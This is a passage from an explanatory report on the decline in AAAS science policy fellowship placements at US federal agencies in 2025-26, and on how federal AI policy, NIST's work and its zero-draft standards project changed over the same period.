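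No class size for 2026-27 has turned up. AAAS did plan to keep working with agencies, since it opened applications for that year in September 2025 for all three branches of government. It later assigned program managers to these parts of the executive branch:

- **Science and technology:** NSF, NIST, NASA, NIH and the US Geological Survey
- **Security and foreign affairs:** Defense, State and Homeland Security
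- **Other departments and agencies:** Energy, Agriculture, Transportation, Treasury, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, and the Fish and Wildlife Service

The manager assignments show where AAAS expected to have fellows, but some of those agencies may have taken none. The list omits two longtime hosts, EPA and the now-closed USAID.

NSF's roster includes no fellows who started in 2025, but it still lists people whose fellowships ended that year as current fellows, so the agency probably hasn't updated it since their fellowships ended.

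### Why placements fell

AAAS has not published a reason for the drop. In early 2025, its newsletter for former fellows quoted Rashada Alexander, the program's director, as writing that the upheaval in government was "affecting our current fellows, incoming cohort, and alumni" (AAAS, 2025). According to the newsletter, AAAS's chief executive, Sudip Parikh, had also testified to Congress about the harm from a federal spending freeze. Neither said how many placements the program had lost.

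The number of placements in Congress held steady. It would probably have fallen too if AAAS had run short of good candidates or scientists had lost interest in policy work. The main difference between the two kinds of placement is that host agencies normally pay for their own fellows. Some applicants may also have avoided the agencies because the jobs looked insecure, but there are no figures on that.

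The closure of USAID explains part of the drop. USAID counted 133 fellows over about four years, which suggests roughly 25 to 45 at any one time if each stayed for one or two years. If it had that many in 2023-24, losing them would account for a fifth to a third of the drop. The rest of the drop must have come from agencies that still exist.

Those agencies were losing staff. APS News (2026), published by the American Physical Society, reported that NSF had lost over 30 percent of its staff since January 2025, NIH around 20 percent, the Energy Department 17 percent and NIST 15 percent. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10 percent. The science agencies' largest losses were in administration and in program management and analysis, the latter being similar to what many fellows do. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* reported that employment across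 all science agencies fell by 94,999 between September 2024 and December 2025, but that only 3,622 of the departures were formal layoffs.

The timing also fits. Finalists for 2025-26 would normally have interviewed with agencies in spring 2025. That February, Trump ordered a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left. Agarwal reported for the Association of American Universities, in *Uncertainties at Science Agencies Continue as Layoffs Begin*, that NSF fired 168 probationary employees on February 18, about a tenth of its workforce, and that many were program officers. An office that had just lost its program officers might have wanted a fellow more, but it would have had less money and fewer people to mentor one.

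Agency placements fell much faster than agency staff, probably because fellowships are easy to cut. An agency can decline to renew a fellowship, or not ask for a new fellow in the spring, without having to fire anyone.

The administration ended the Presidential Management Fellows program, a separate route into government for people with recent graduate degrees (Fortune, *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows*, 2025). There is no sign that it singled out AAAS's program, and AAAS kept recruiting.

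### Cuts to research security offices

The February 2025 firings also affected research security offices. Toby Smith, a senior vice president at the Association of American Universities, said that cutting these offices at NSF and NIH would make it harder to carry out congressional requirements. Universities still had to comply, but there would be fewer officials to write the remaining rules and answer questions.

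NIH also lost Michael Lauer, whose office had led many of its research security investigations. Agarwal does not say how many research security staff lost their jobs or mention any policy fellows among them.

### A fellowship outside government

In spring 2025 Alexander announced that AAAS was looking for private organizations to join a pilot program. AAAS (2025) told its former fellows that it already had a framework, a timeline and estimated costs to show potential partners. The pilot became the Pathways to Policy Fellowship, which places scientists in nonprofits, companies and think tanks. Its first six fellows joined the 2025-26 class.

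Six places replace only a small fraction of the 135 lost in the executive branch, and the work is different. A Pathways fellow at a think tank can publish a critique of a federal rule but is not in the agency while officials write it.

AAAS also kept a special group of six AI fellows in Congress in 2025-26. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) lists Pathways and another congressional AI group as the new opportunities for 2026-27. The fellowship's dedicated AI places were therefore in Congress, while agency fellows who wanted to work on AI had to find an office that did.

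One fellow, Thoin Begum, may have moved from an agency to a nonprofit. NSF's roster lists Begum in the Office of Integrative Activities for 2024-26, and someone of the same name later held a fellowship at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. No source confirms that they are the same person.

### From AI safety to adoption and security

Three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the government's goal and called for a plan to achieve it. The White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 policy actions. NIST was to lead 31 of them and support 15 others, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). The agency lost 15 percent of its staff over the same period.

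The plan still included AI diplomacy but changed its purpose. Under the plan, State and Commerce were to use international bodies, including standards organizations, to promote rules that favor innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. AI and human rights, Dunietz's former subject at State, is not among these aims.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported that the new center would be industry's main contact in government for testing AI. It would develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and make voluntary testing agreements with companies. By March 2026 its focus areas also included promoting American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China, according to a NIST presentation (2026).

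CAISI continued to test advanced models. Its work includes looking for security weaknesses and foreign influence in AI systems, and checking whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does most of the agency's standards work, has the broader job of measuring whether AI is trustworthy.

### The 2026 order on frontier models

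In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington (NPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a process for the government to examine such models early.

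Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The company and the government choose those partners together so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses first.

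Every step is voluntary for the company, whereas Biden's order required companies to report safety tests. The new order also bars using this process to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift in emphasis from AI safety, such as giving AI systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

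The new order gave NIST a smaller role than Biden's order had. Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency run the process, and NIST's director is one of several officials they must consult. NIST had already been testing models under its own agreements. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that had submitted models.

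A policy fellow could have worked on the order, since AAAS assigned managers for 2026-27 to Treasury, Defense, Homeland Security and NIST. But the order names no fellow, and because the tests are classified, a fellow who helped design one might never be able to say so. To add technical staff, the order used another program, the United States Tech Force, and directed the government's personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

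In late September 2026 Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order applies the United States Code's definition of AI to the new term, so policies still cover the same systems. CAISI became CAISSI, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In November the center asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The deadline for comments is February 22 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

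### The fellows' AI policy group

Policy fellows founded the AAAS STPF AI Policy Affinity Group in 2022, and its leaders have come from four agencies. The group lists 13 events between December 2024 and October 2025. In March 2025, fellows visited the AI Assurance and Discovery Lab at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. Staff demonstrated how they do AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system works as intended and that its risks are under control. The fellows also discussed how to explain risks to decision-makers.

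In May 2025 the group held a career talk with Ben Della Roca on executive orders about AI, AI's energy needs, and how agencies work together on national security. The group listed Della Roca under the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, but it's unclear whether he still worked at the White House. Dunietz spoke in June, and on the same day members discussed the book *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote it.

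Five of the 13 entries are reports on other organizations' events, all attended by Claire Lunde, a fellow in NSF's computing directorate. The subjects ranged from AI in medicine to legal protection for AI company employees who report risks.

These events taught fellows about AI policy, but there is no evidence that the events changed policy. The group says it has also organized "collaborative projects" on subjects including technical standards, but its list of activities includes no draft rules, public comments or standards. A fellow could have used an idea from the MITRE visit in an agency's contract for an AI system, but showing that would require the contract or an account from someone in the fellow's office.

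### NIST's zero drafts

NIST's "zero drafts" project is the clearest case of a former fellow making AI policy in this period. Companies and others wanted AI standards quickly, but they also wanted a wider range of people to help write them, which usually takes longer. The project began in March 2025 as an attempt to do both.

Private standards bodies normally start with a proposal from their members and work toward consensus. NIST's idea is to give them a detailed draft to start from. NIST describes the process in five steps:

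1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to choose, how broadly to define them and what existing work to use.
2. For each chosen topic, it publishes a concept paper or outline.
3. After receiving comments, it writes a full draft of the standard.
4. It revises the draft in further rounds of comment.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

The body then puts the proposal through its usual process, and its members may change the text. A zero draft therefore has no authority as a standard, and even the final standard would be voluntary.

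NIST offered four topics in 2025 and picked two, documentation and testing. It set aside a common vocabulary for AI systems and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content. The 2024 report that Dunietz helped write was about reducing those risks. NIST says it based its choice on the comments it received and tried to avoid overlap with standards already in progress.

The documentation draft came out in July 2026, almost 17 months after the project began. It lists what developers should or could tell the public about their models and data sets. For instance, a hospital choosing a system to sort patients' messages could check the developer's documentation to see whether the developer had tested it in Spanish. NIST took comments until September 16 and said the next version might be the last.

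The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July. NIST intends it to help organizations decide what they need to test and why, without focusing on particular methods. This makes agreement easier, but two companies could follow the same standard and produce results that aren't comparable.

ANSI coordinates private standards work in the United States. Its *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) confirms that NIST plans to submit the finished draft to a standards body. No final version or submission had turned up by early December 2026. It is not yet clear whether the project saves time, because the formal process has not begun.

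The draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026) lists only Amironesei and Dunietz as authors. Dunietz, as head of NIST's AI Standards and Guidelines Group, also presented the project in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. He did this work as a NIST employee, at least two years after joining the agency.

The project also gives current fellows an unusual chance to leave a public record, because NIST publishes the comments it receives and may acknowledge significant contributions in the final document. A fellow would still need the host office's permission to comment on a subject related to the fellowship.
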